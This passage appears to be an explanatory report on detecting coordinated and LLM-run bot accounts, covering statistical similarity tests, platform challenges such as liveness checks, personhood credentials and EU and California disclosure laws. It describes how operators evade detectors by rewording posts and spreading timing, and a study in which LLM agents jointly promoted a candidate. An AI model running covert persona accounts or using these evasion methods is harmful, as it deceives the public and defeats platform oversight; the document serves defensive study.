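Researchers therefore give rare items more weight. Silva, Pote and colleagues (2026), in *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior*, multiply each count by ln(1 + N/n), where N is the number of accounts and n is the number that used the item. If 10 of 10,000 accounts shared each obscure page and 5,000 shared the story, the weights are 6.9 for each page and 1.1 for the story. A and B then have a similarity of 0.95, while C's similarity falls to 0.17 with A and 0.21 with B. Any threshold between 0.21 and 0.95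 links only A and B.

Real data rarely have such an obvious threshold. *Socio-Linguistic Characteristics of Coordinated Inauthentic Accounts* (2023) keeps the most similar 0.5 per cent when comparing retweets. For posting times, it requires a cosine similarity above 0.99, a cutoff it calls arbitrary. *Uncovering Coordinated Cross-Platform Information Operations* (2024) filters a network of about 2,000 accounts discussing the US election down to 34. Such strict filtering avoids false positives, but nobody knows how many coordinated accounts it discards. *Coordinated Behavior on Social Media in 2019 UK General Election* (2020) measures coordination on a continuous scale instead of using a single threshold.

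### Five billion pairs

The base-rate problem is worse for pairs of accounts than for single accounts because there are far more pairs. A population of n accounts contains n × (n − 1) / 2 pairs, so 100,000 accounts make about 5 billion pairs. If a detector wrongly links one pair in a million, it produces about 5,000 false links.

Suppose one operator runs 50 of the accounts and the detector correctly ties every pair of them, which makes 1,225 true ties. Only about 20 per cent of all the ties would be true, and about 9,500 people would have a false tie to another account. Doubling the number of accounts would quadruple the number of pairs, so a threshold that works for one hashtag may fail on a whole platform.

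False ties can form dense clusters, just as the ties among an operator's accounts do. Supporters of the same football club, for example, resemble each other for the same reason, so many of them are falsely tied together. If false ties were random, looking for clusters would solve most of this problem. With 5,000 random ties among 100,000 accounts, the chance of finding even one triangle (three accounts all tied to each other) is about 1 in 6,000, while the operator's 50 accounts form 19,600 triangles.

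### Comparison with chance

A chance model estimates how similar two accounts would be if they acted independently. Silva and colleagues start from a list of which account used which item, and imagine shuffling the items. The shuffle keeps each account as active and each item as popular as before, but removes any connection between particular accounts. They approximate this by drawing 100,000 random similarities for each combination of activity levels. The p-value for a pair is roughly the share of these draws that are at least as high as the pair's real similarity.

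In data from a Cuban influence operation, two pairs of accounts each had a hashtag similarity of about 0.74. The p-value was below 0.01 for the less active pair but above 0.9 for the more active pair, because independent accounts that post that much usually have even more similar hashtags. Typical chance similarity rose from about 0.2 for accounts that had used hashtags 10 times to above 0.9 for those that had used them 500 times.

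Among billions of pairs, however, a p-value below 0.01 is weak evidence. Even with a cutoff at the smallest p-value that 100,000 draws can produce, about 1 in 100,000, up to 50,000 of 5 billion unrelated pairs could look suspicious by chance. Adding independent traces reduces this number. If an unrelated pair has a 1 in 1,000 chance of looking suspicious on each of three traces, it has a 1 in a billion chance of looking suspicious on all three, which leaves about five false ties. Real traces are not fully independent, though, because people who share the same link often also use the same hashtag.

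Silva and colleagues combined the p-values for reposts, hashtags and links by multiplying them, and tested the method on nine operations that platforms had exposed. The AUC averaged about 0.75. It was almost perfect for a Venezuelan operation but only 0.34 for one of the Iranian ones, where ordinary accounts tended to look more coordinated than the operation's own. About half of the operations' accounts were too inactive to test. About half of the accounts tested belonged to an operation, a far higher share than a platform would normally face.

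Detection also depends heavily on the model used to estimate how often accounts would post at similar times by chance. Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä (2026), in *Statistical Detectability of Coordination*, applied four such models to 26 operations and seven traces. Under a model that allows for people reacting to a viral post at the same moment, only 36 per cent of the combinations of operation and trace had a signal strong enough for fast methods to detect. Under a model that treats nearly every similarity in timing as suspicious, 84 per cent did.

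Their methods also found a group denser than chance in almost every dataset, whether or not that group was the operation. When they combined all the traces, typically only 4 to 22 per cent of the accounts in the group belonged to the operation, depending on the chance model. A dense group is therefore a reason to look more closely, but is not enough to show that one operator controls its accounts.

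Some groups are too small to detect at all. Iannucci and colleagues measure a group's signal as the average of −ln p − 1 over its pairs, which is 0 for independent accounts. For a small group of k accounts among n, they prove that no method is reliable if the signal is below

√(2 ln(n/k) / (k − 1)).

The fast methods they analyse need a stronger signal, √n / (k − 1). For a population of 10,000 accounts, the table converts both limits into a value that the geometric mean of the group's p-values must stay below. For independent accounts, the geometric mean is 0.37.

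| Accounts in the group | Limit for any method | Limit for the fast methods |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.11 | 0.000006 |
| 100 | 0.27 | 0.13 |

If the group's p-values have a geometric mean of 0.01, the fast methods should find a group of 100 accounts but miss a group of 10. These formulas assume that pairs are independent, so they are only a rough guide to real networks.

In theory, combining M independent traces of equal strength divides these limits by √M, so four traces would each need only half the signal. The gain in the 26 operations was smaller. A typical pair of accounts shared activity on only one or two of the seven traces, and members of the same operation took part in different activities.

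### Why fans and activists look coordinated

These methods assume that genuine users act independently and therefore have little behaviour in common, as *Unmasking the Web of Deceit* (2023) explains. But fan communities and activists often act together. Fans of a singer may agree to post a hashtag at eight o'clock, and campaigners may circulate a message for supporters to paste. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) points out that memes, viral trends and shared identities can also lead people to behave alike without any plan.

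Shuffling does not correct for this, because it controls only for how active each account is and how popular each item is. Two fans of a little-known singer will look much more alike than chance would predict. The similarity the detector finds is real, and such fans are sometimes coordinating, but that doesn't mean one operator controls them.

Traces of identity, such as usernames, can be better evidence of common control. Pacheco and colleagues used a log of requests to Botometer to find 7,879 Twitter accounts in groups that had shared usernames. One group of six accounts passed seven names among themselves, including @ProTrumpMvmt and @AntiTrumpMvmt, and apparently tried to raise money from both sides, which genuine activists would have little reason to do.

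Effort may also distinguish volunteers from people hired to post. *Coordination patterns reveal online political astroturfing across the world* argues that participants in campaigns disguised as grassroots movements do not care about the cause, so many put little work into creating distinctive personas or varying their posts. This difference may not last, since a language model can do that work for a thousand accounts at very little cost.

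### Traces that survive rewording

In *TeleTwin*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) tested which traces remain when a language model writes a campaign. They planted artificial campaigns among up to 195 real channels on Telegram, a messaging service where channels broadcast to subscribers. The real channels covered the Israel–Gaza and Israel–Iran conflicts in the summer of 2025. Most campaigns had ten channels, each imitating the style of a real one. Every day, each channel published ten ordinary posts as cover and one to four posts promoting an invented story.

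| Trace | AUC when the trace is present | How the operator hides it | AUC afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical text | 1.00 | reword every post | 0.36–0.53 |
| Same link within an hour | 1.00 | leave out the link | no better than guessing |
| Posts in the same two minutes | 0.95–0.97 | spread posts over six hours | 0.42–0.54 |
| Similar words, in reworded posts | 0.86–0.93 | use a story without distinctive names | 0.74–0.80 |
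| Similar meaning | 1.00 | also post once a day, not four times | 0.87–0.94 |

An operator can easily remove the first three traces. Similarity of meaning is harder to remove because a campaign has to repeat its message. To measure it, Antonakaki and Ioannidis used a multilingual model that converts posts with similar meanings into similar lists of numbers, then compared the lists using cosine similarity. Their detector found campaigns that mixed English and Russian as easily as it found the others.

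Quiet campaigns were hard to pick out despite an AUC of 0.87 to 0.94. On average, no more than one of the ten most suspicious channels belonged to the campaign. In the harder of the two quiet campaigns, a threshold that caught 80 per cent of the campaign's channels also flagged 16.6 per cent of the ordinary ones. With ten campaign channels and 195 ordinary ones, that would mean about 32 false alarms and eight correct detections.

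The false alarms were also unevenly distributed. The detector flagged 30 per cent of channels devoted to alternative geopolitics and 27 per cent of those aligned with Iran, but only 2 per cent of Palestinian and Arab channels. Some of these groups were small, so the exact rates are uncertain. Channels that relay the same sources naturally resemble each other. A moderator who relied on this detector would investigate some political communities far more often than others.

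If the operator has a website to promote, as the operator of fox8 did, the accounts will share links to it however their posts are worded. Rewording doesn't hide connections between accounts either. The fox8 bots followed one another, which would have been just as visible if their posts had been perfect. An operator who only wants to spread an opinion and doesn't connect the accounts to one another may leave neither sign.

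What accounts post does not affect the infrastructure they share, such as internet addresses. Outsiders usually cannot see this infrastructure, but they sometimes try to infer it from events. After strikes on data centres of the Russian technology company Yandex, viral claims about the AfD, MAGA and Reform UK suggested that Russian bots had fallen silent. Graphika's *Yandex Strikes, Russian Bots and Influence Operations* examined the claims and found no notable decline. A sudden silence would have been evidence that many accounts depended on the same servers, but its absence doesn't show that they have different operators, because a single operator could be using servers elsewhere.

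Similar writing may also reveal that accounts share a language model. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) describes a system that can look for accounts that post at the same time and have similar machine-written language. Similar language alone is weak evidence of common control, because many unrelated people use the same few models.

Antonakaki and Ioannidis repeated their test in a simulation where a language model also wrote the ordinary channels' posts. The ordinary channels' similarity scores were about 40 times as high as those of real channels, and the AUC of the meaning-based detector fell from 1.00 to about 0.6. The simulated channels' posts were probably more alike than those of real people using chatbots would be, since the channels all reacted to the same news feed. Still, campaigns will stand out less as more people use language models to write their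 posts.

Many operators have not needed such precautions. *Crude, Commercial, and Self-Referential* (2026) analyses 734,173 coordinated Chinese-language accounts that posted 495 million times on X between May 2024 and March 2026. As its title suggests, much of this activity was unsophisticated.

### Adding up weak evidence from text

An unreliable detector of machine-written text can still reveal a campaign if a researcher counts how many posts it flags. Suppose it flags 5 per cent of human posts and 60 per cent of machine-written ones. Among 1,000 human posts on a topic in an hour, it will flag about 50, and rarely more than 65. If a campaign writes 100 of the 1,000 posts, the number rises to about 105. About 45 of those flagged posts are human, so a moderator cannot tell which ones are machine-written, but can see that the total is unusual. A campaign that writes only 10 of the posts raises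 the number to about 56, which could easily happen by chance.

In experiments reported in *Lost in Transformation*, Grimme, Pohl and colleagues (2023) also found that they could detect campaigns despite unreliable classifiers, provided that a large amount of artificial content appeared at the same time.

*Tracing artificial campaigns in social media streams* (Grimme, 2026), published in PLOS ONE in November, applies the idea to "micro-campaigns". Grimme used GPT to write messages, placed them in streams of real posts and compared several detectors. The best was based on RoBERTa, an older language model that researchers often train to classify text. Grimme then grouped the results for individual messages by user, period and topic, which revealed clear patterns from the synthetic campaigns. An account that posts machine-written text every day stands out in the results by user, while a hundred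 accounts that post once each are easier to find by period or topic.

In data from the 2024 US presidential election, the method showed increasing amounts of AI-generated content, and coordinated activity across users, periods and emerging topics. The synthetic campaigns are a better test of the method, because nobody knows for certain which election posts a model wrote. Some of the increase may have come from ordinary supporters who had started using chatbots. People also respond to breaking news at the same time, which can look like a campaign on an emerging topic.

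*Exposing Cross-Platform Coordinated Inauthentic Activity* (2024) works in the opposite order, first finding coordinated accounts and then checking their posts for machine-written text. This makes a text detector more precise because machine-written text is more common among the posts it checks. The detector in the example above has a precision of 11 per cent on a platform where 1 per cent of posts are machine-written, but 92 per cent in a coordinated group where half are.

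### Coordination among language-model agents

Traditional operators had to tell their accounts what to post or write a script for them. *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues, 2025) examined whether language-model agents would coordinate without such instructions. The study simulated a social network of 50 agents, 10 of which had to promote a political candidate and a hashtag. The other 40 represented ordinary users, half of whom shared the candidate's views.

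The researchers ran three versions. In the first, the ten campaign agents knew only their goal. In the second, they also knew who their teammates were. In the third, the agents reviewed their results every five rounds and proposed strategies, and a separate agent combined the proposals into a joint plan.

| Measure | Goal only | Teammates known | Joint planning | Ordinary agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
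| Similarity of original posts | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.61–0.63 |
| Similarity of reposts | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.11 |
| Share of reposts from teammates | 82% | 96% | 94% | not applicable |

Knowing who their teammates were made the agents support each other about as much as planning together did. Agents that knew only their goal already resembled each other much more than ordinary agents did. This second result matters more for detection, because it means that accounts may still leave traces of common control when their operator gives them no script.

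The set-up probably exaggerates this resemblance. All the agents used the same model, and the ten campaign agents had to promote the same candidate and hashtag. The ordinary agents belonged to two opposing camps, which would lower their average similarity. No one told the campaign agents to avoid detection, whereas a real operator could give each agent a different argument and forbid the agents to repost one another.

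Keeping agents apart might reduce the operator's influence. Ordinary agents reposted the average campaign post 0.75 times in the first version and 1.19 times with joint planning. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* cites evidence that interacting agents can develop shared conventions spontaneously. If that happens on real platforms, agents with different operators might look coordinated.

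Coordination detection compares accounts with each other, so it cannot find an agent that poses as one person with a single account. Better chance models and additional traces would not change this. Someone who wants to make an opinion look popular usually needs many accounts, but a fraudster who befriends one victim at a time may need only one.

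## What platforms can do with an uncertain score

A platform that suspects an account of being a bot can show its posts to fewer people, label it, challenge its user to prove they are human, or suspend it. These responses do very different amounts of harm to a real person, so the rule for setting thresholds gives a different one for each. For example, a platform that considers an unnecessary challenge a tenth as bad as a missed bot should challenge any account with more than a 9 per cent chance of being a bot, but that threshold would be far too low for suspensions.

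| Response | Harm to a wrongly flagged person | How easily the mistake can be reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Reduced reach | Fewer people read their posts, often without their knowing | The platform can restore reach, but only if it discovers the mistake |
| Label | Readers distrust what they write | The platform can remove the label, but some readers will remember it |
| Challenge | A short delay and some loss of privacy, or exclusion if they cannot complete it | Passing the challenge usually settles the matter |
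| Suspension | They lose their posts, contacts and sometimes income | They have to appeal, which takes time and may fail |

Mistakes are hardest to discover when a platform reduces an account's reach, even though this looks like a mild measure. Users who don't know their reach was reduced won't complain, so the platform never learns that the score was wrong. A challenge lets most people correct the mistake themselves, and the results help the platform measure how reliable its scores are.

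Labels work best when developers ask for them. Developers can register for the "App" label that Reddit introduced in March 2026 for permitted automated accounts. But PPC Land (2026) reports that a human moderator who uses a script for repetitive tasks could also receive the label, even if that person writes every comment in an ordinary browser. Such a moderator would look like a machine to readers.

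X acknowledges on its help page about suspensions that it sometimes suspends real people by mistake, and promises to work with them to restore their accounts. In the discussion of Reddit's announcement, one user described losing an Instagram account after Instagram mistook it for an automated one. She sent videos of herself, but they did not help, and she found no human to appeal to. Her case shows how much the harm of a false positive depends on the appeals process, though a single complaint can't establish how often people lose accounts this way.

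Platforms can also start with a milder response and escalate. An archived version of Reddit's policy lists "asking you nicely to knock it off" before suspensions, restrictions and bans. A warning makes sense for a person who posts too much, but it will do little to deter an operator with a thousand accounts.

### Platform data and outside data

Platforms deciding which accounts to challenge have much better evidence than outside researchers do. They can see which devices and network addresses an account uses and how it signed up. If 50 accounts with different names and writing styles all log in from the same phone, the platform can see a connection that outsiders can't. This evidence is not conclusive either, because families share devices and a university may have thousands of students behind one network address. Operators can also disguise their addresses with proxies, which pass their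 traffic through other people's computers.

Outsiders sometimes lose access to even the little account information they have. In January 2025, Reddit's volunteer moderators reported that bot farms were using a new privacy setting to hide their accounts' posting histories. Moderators checking a suspicious account could not see those histories, although Reddit's own detection systems still had access to them. X has moved slightly toward showing outsiders more. According to TechRound, its head of product, Nikita Bier, announced a panel showing an account's location, its age and the number of times it has changed its username.

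This difference in access makes platforms' claims hard to check. Reddit says it removes an average of 100,000 bot accounts a day. X said it had removed 42,000 chatbot accounts in its July 2026 campaign (The News International, *X removes 42,000 AI chatbot accounts, wins praise from users*, 2026). Neither figure shows how many of the accounts belonged to people. If 99 per cent of Reddit's removals were correct, it would still remove 1,000 people's accounts a day. A high count could also mean either that detection works well or that operators replace accounts as fast as the platform removes them.

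Estimates of how many bots remain are no easier to verify. *AB 410* (2025), an analysis of a proposed bot law by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, cites Meta's estimate that about 3 per cent of its accounts were fake in late 2024 and an outside estimate that 25 to 68 per cent of Twitter accounts were bots in 2022. These estimates cover different companies and years, so the gap between them doesn't show that Meta is undercounting.

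*Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) says there is no standard way to measure how many accounts AI systems run, and suggests independent audits and better data access for researchers. An auditor with access to device and sign-up records could inspect a random sample of removed accounts to estimate precision, and a random sample of the remaining accounts to estimate how many bots the platform misses. Researchers without such access can still open test accounts. The California analysis cites a study by Kristina Radivojevic and colleagues, who ran bots based on models such as ChatGPT on several platforms and found that the platforms did not remove them. Such tests can reveal missed bots, but they can't measure how many people a platform wrongly suspends.

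### A challenge after the score

Challenging flagged accounts can make a weak score much more useful. If 1,000 of 100,000 accounts are bots, the unrounded error rates from Rauchfleisch and Kaiser's simulation mean that the score flags 200 bots and 2,428 humans, so fewer than 8 per cent of the flagged accounts are bots. If the platform then challenges all of them, and 95 per cent of the humans and 10 per cent of the bots pass, 180 bots and about 121 humans fail. About 60 per cent of the accounts that fail are therefore bots.

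| | Flagged | Pass the challenge | Fail the challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bots | 200 | 20 | 180 |
| Humans | 2,428 | 2,307 | 121 |

About 60 per cent of the accounts that fail the challenge are bots. Suspending every account that fails would affect 121 people, compared with 2,428 if the platform suspended every flagged account. But the challenge does not catch the 800 bots that the score never flagged, so the two stages together catch only 18 per cent of all bots.

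The result depends heavily on the assumed pass rates. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Bots that fail | Humans who fail | Share of failures that are bots |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 180 | 121 | 60% |
| 50% of bots pass | 100 | 121 | 45% |
| 90% of bots pass | 20 | 121 | 14% |
| 99% of humans pass | 180 | 24 | 88% |
| 30% of flagged humans never respond | 180 | 813 | 18% |
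| The platform challenges all 100,000 accounts | 900 | 4,950 | 15% |

Bot scores often flag people who rarely log in, and these people may not respond to a verification check. A platform can reduce the harm by restricting such an account only until its owner returns and passes the check. Somebody who is away for three months loses little if they can restore the account in a minute.

A second attempt would also help people who failed because of a bad camera angle. If attempts were independent, about six people would fail twice, compared with 162 bots. But someone without a working camera will fail every time, so the platform also needs to offer another kind of check.

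Because a challenge does less harm than a suspension, the platform can use a lower threshold. With a recall of 80 per cent and a false positive rate of 20 per cent, the score would flag 800 bots and 19,800 people. Of these, 720 bots and 990 people would fail the challenge. That is four times as many bots as before but eight times as many people, so a lower threshold is worthwhile only if people who fail can easily get their accounts back.

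How often bots pass a challenge depends on their operators as well as their software. An operator with five accounts can pass each challenge personally on a phone. An operator with a thousand accounts would need nearly 17 hours at a minute each, or would have to pay other people to do it. A challenge therefore hinders large operations much more than small ones.

### X's liveness check

X introduced a check of this kind in October 2026. *X adds liveness check to counter bots* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that X sends the check when its systems detect activity that suggests a bot may be running an account. The user has to record a selfie video or use Face ID or Touch ID, Apple's face and fingerprint systems for unlocking a device. X plans to add a third option, waving a hand in front of the camera. MediaPost's *X Asks Flagged Accounts To Prove Their 'Liveness'* (2026) also describes the check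 as a requirement for flagged accounts.

Liveness detection aims to distinguish a living person in front of a sensor from a photograph or other imitation (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining liveness detection*). The international standard for testing it, ISO/IEC 30107, uses separate error rates for imitations that pass and real people who fail. These correspond to the two rates assumed in the example, 10 and 5 per cent. Hutchinson's description of X's check gives neither rate, and without them nobody outside X can calculate how many of the accounts that fail belong to people.

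People can fail a selfie check because of poor lighting, a badly positioned face, glasses, hats or a faulty camera, according to Sumsub, a company that sells identity checks. Adler and colleagues note that striking a pose on a live video call used to be reasonable evidence that someone was real, but AI avatars can increasingly do this too. An operator can also try to bypass the camera and feed generated video directly into the app.

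Face ID and Touch ID avoid sending X a video of the user's face, but they show only that someone has unlocked a device that already recognised them. An operator could pass this check for many accounts with the same phone unless X also limited the number of accounts per device.

A liveness check is a suitable response to bot-like posting because that evidence is ambiguous. Graham and Carlon (2026) point out in *On the Internet no-one knows you're not a bot* that people also post repetitively by hand, so bot-like posting does not prove automation. A person who does this can pass a liveness check, whereas a score based on posting behaviour would keep flagging them.

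### Checks on other platforms

Reddit announced similar checks in March 2026. According to Biometric Update, Reddit may ask accounts that show signs of automation, such as posting very fast, to verify that a human runs them. Reddit says it will do this rarely. Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown* reports that the company would begin with Face ID and passkeys (sign-in keys stored on a device) and may restrict accounts that fail. Reddit considers government IDs the least private option and intends to use them only where the law requires it.

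Passkeys, like Face ID, suggest that a human did something but cannot show that two accounts belong to different people. In Biometric Update's *Reddit CEO weighs biometrics, passkeys for proof of personhood*, Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, says the aim is to find out whether a human is using Reddit now, "regardless of the tooling you're using". Reddit accordingly has no sitewide rule against AI-written posts, though individual communities can ban them. This policy lets people use a language model to polish their writing, but someone who posts a model's text all day and occasionally touches a fingerprint reader would also pass.

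Reddit also wants to use reports from its users, including comments that call an account a bot, to decide which accounts are suspicious. Users objected that people could report those they disagree with to force them to verify. Someone with an unpopular opinion might then face more checks than others, even if the checks were always accurate.

Google began testing a hand-gesture check for reCAPTCHA, its widely used test for distinguishing people from programs. McNeal (2026) explains in *Google wants you to prove you're human* that the check analyses webcam videos of a hand performing actions such as a wave. People who cannot do this get a visual or audio puzzle instead. People without a webcam or with certain disabilities need that alternative, but it also means that a bot has to pass only whichever test it finds easiest.

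Meta compares a selfie video with the pictures on a user's profile. Meta's *How are we using facial recognition technology to confirm your identity?* says that if the two don't match, the case may go to a human reviewer or the user can try another method. The New World (2026) describes a newer Meta scheme that uses the same comparison to mark people as "verified" humans and deletes the videos within 30 days. Unlike a check that accepts any live face, the comparison should stop an operator who has stolen someone else's photographs, but it cannot automatically verify a person whose profile has no pictures of their face.

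### Personhood credentials

The checks that rely on a device or accept any live face do not stop one person from verifying many accounts. Personhood credentials are meant to prevent this without revealing who the person is. Adler and colleagues require that an issuer give each person only one credential, and that nobody be able to link the person's activity across services, even if the issuer and the services share their data.

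To enrol, a person might show an identity document at a government office or have their iris scanned. The issuer then stores a credential on their phone. When they open an account on a forum, the phone creates a pseudonym for that forum and a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that they have a valid credential without revealing which one. If they try to open a second account, the forum recognises the pseudonym and can refuse. On another site the phone uses a different pseudonym, so the two sites cannot tell that the accounts belong to the same person.

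An operator would then need a thousand people's credentials to run a thousand accounts. But the limit applies separately to each issuer, so a forum that accepts five issuers might allow one person five accounts.

World ID, the best-known system of this type, verifies people with an iris scan. RMIT's *The Repost* (2026) reports that Tinder and Zoom adopted it in April, and Reddit has named it as a possible method. Adler and Hitzig worked at OpenAI, whose chief executive, Sam Altman, also co-founded the company behind World ID. Their paper does not endorse a particular system and discusses several drawbacks.

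One drawback of these credentials is reduced privacy. Cryptography can hide which credential a person uses, but the issuer still has to examine a document or a body at enrolment. Some governments restricted data collection by Worldcoin, as World ID's project was then called, because they believed it broke local law. Credentials also don't stop websites from tracking people in other ways. Even a private system may discourage dissidents from speaking if they do not trust it.

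Credentials can also exclude people. About 850 million people have no official identity document, and refugees may struggle to obtain or keep a credential. A hostile government could refuse credentials to its critics. Adler and colleagues suggest using credentials only for optional features of a service, but readers may still dismiss posts by people without one as the work of bots.

Wrongful suspensions would also become more serious. At present, a person who is wrongly suspended can usually open another account. With credentials, the platform could recognise their pseudonym and refuse them, as it would a banned operator. A platform that makes suspensions harder to evade therefore needs better evidence before it suspends anyone and a better way to appeal.

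Operators can steal credentials or buy them from people who don't need them. If each cost 20 dollars, a thousand accounts would cost 20,000 dollars. That would make it unprofitable to sell fake followers at 12 dollars per thousand, but a well-funded political campaign might pay it. Issuers can limit theft by letting people cancel a lost credential and get a new one. But if replacement is too easy, one person could collect several credentials and sell the spares.

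Most importantly for LLM-driven accounts, a credential shows only that a person enrolled. Someone can open an account with their own credential and then let a language model run it. Adler and colleagues give the example of a dating app that bans AI-written conversations but cannot easily tell when a verified user breaks the rule. They suggest looking for signs such as activity at all hours of the day, so the platform would still need a behavioural detector, with the same risk of false positives.

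They also want people to be able to use their credentials to vouch for AI agents. A marketplace could then let a software assistant negotiate for its owner, and suspend the owner's right to verify assistants if the assistant cheated someone. Such a system would deliberately verify accounts that no person is writing from, but it could still limit how many agents each person runs.

### Disclosure laws in the EU and California

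Laws can require bots to identify themselves, which would make detection unnecessary if everyone obeyed. Under Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, a company that provides an AI system designed to interact with people must make sure they know it is an AI system, unless this is obvious. The article's duties have applied since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026). The Commission's draft guidance from May 2026 included social media bots among its examples. CMS, a law firm, puts the maximum fine at 15 million euros or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

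Article 50 also requires providers to mark AI-generated content so that software can recognise it. Providers of systems on the market before August have until 2 December 2026 to comply (Goodwin, *Not Delayed, Not Deferred*, 2026). Marking may not help much with short posts, because an operator can weaken or remove the mark by having another model reword the text. People who use AI to publish text that informs the public about matters of public interest must also disclose that they used AI, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

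California's bot law, SB 1001, has been in force since July 2019 and is much narrower. It prohibits using a bot to deceive people in California about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote. Akin Gump's *California’s New Bot Law Prohibits Use of Undeclared Bots* (2019) quotes the law's definition of a bot, an account where "all or substantially all" of the actions or posts are not the result of a person. An operator who discloses the bot is not liable, and the law exempts platforms. A bot that befriends strangers without selling anything or mentioning an election seems to fall outside the law.

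An account on which a person pastes in posts from a language model might also fall outside the definition, since the posting is not automated. AB 410, a bill introduced in 2025, would have closed both gaps. Its March 2025 version extended the definition to accounts whose posts come from generative AI, and required every bot to identify itself before any interaction and answer truthfully when asked. The bill did not become law. A committee held it back on 29 August 2025, according to the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 410* (2025) record.

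According to EPIC, a privacy organisation, another Californian law requires operators of companion chatbots to tell users they know are minors that they are talking to an AI, and to remind them every three hours. This law covers people who have chosen to use a chatbot, not those who unknowingly meet one on social media. California's AI Transparency Act, in force since August 2026, requires large providers to mark generated images, video and audio, but not text.

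All these duties affect honest operators most. A newspaper or shop with a known address will label its chatbot because a regulator could easily fine it. To fine a covert operator, the regulator has to detect the bot and then identify whoever runs it, who may be in another country. According to the California committee's analysis, "bad actors likely would not disclose" their bots, but disclosure by others would make people more alert.

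Requiring disclosure still helps platforms, because they can treat undeclared automation as a violation without proving malicious intent. For readers, however, a missing label is weak evidence that an account belongs to a person. If 2,000 of 100,000 accounts are bots and half of them disclose it, the share of bots among unlabelled accounts falls only from 2 to about 1 per cent, and the remaining bots are the ones whose operators chose to hide them.
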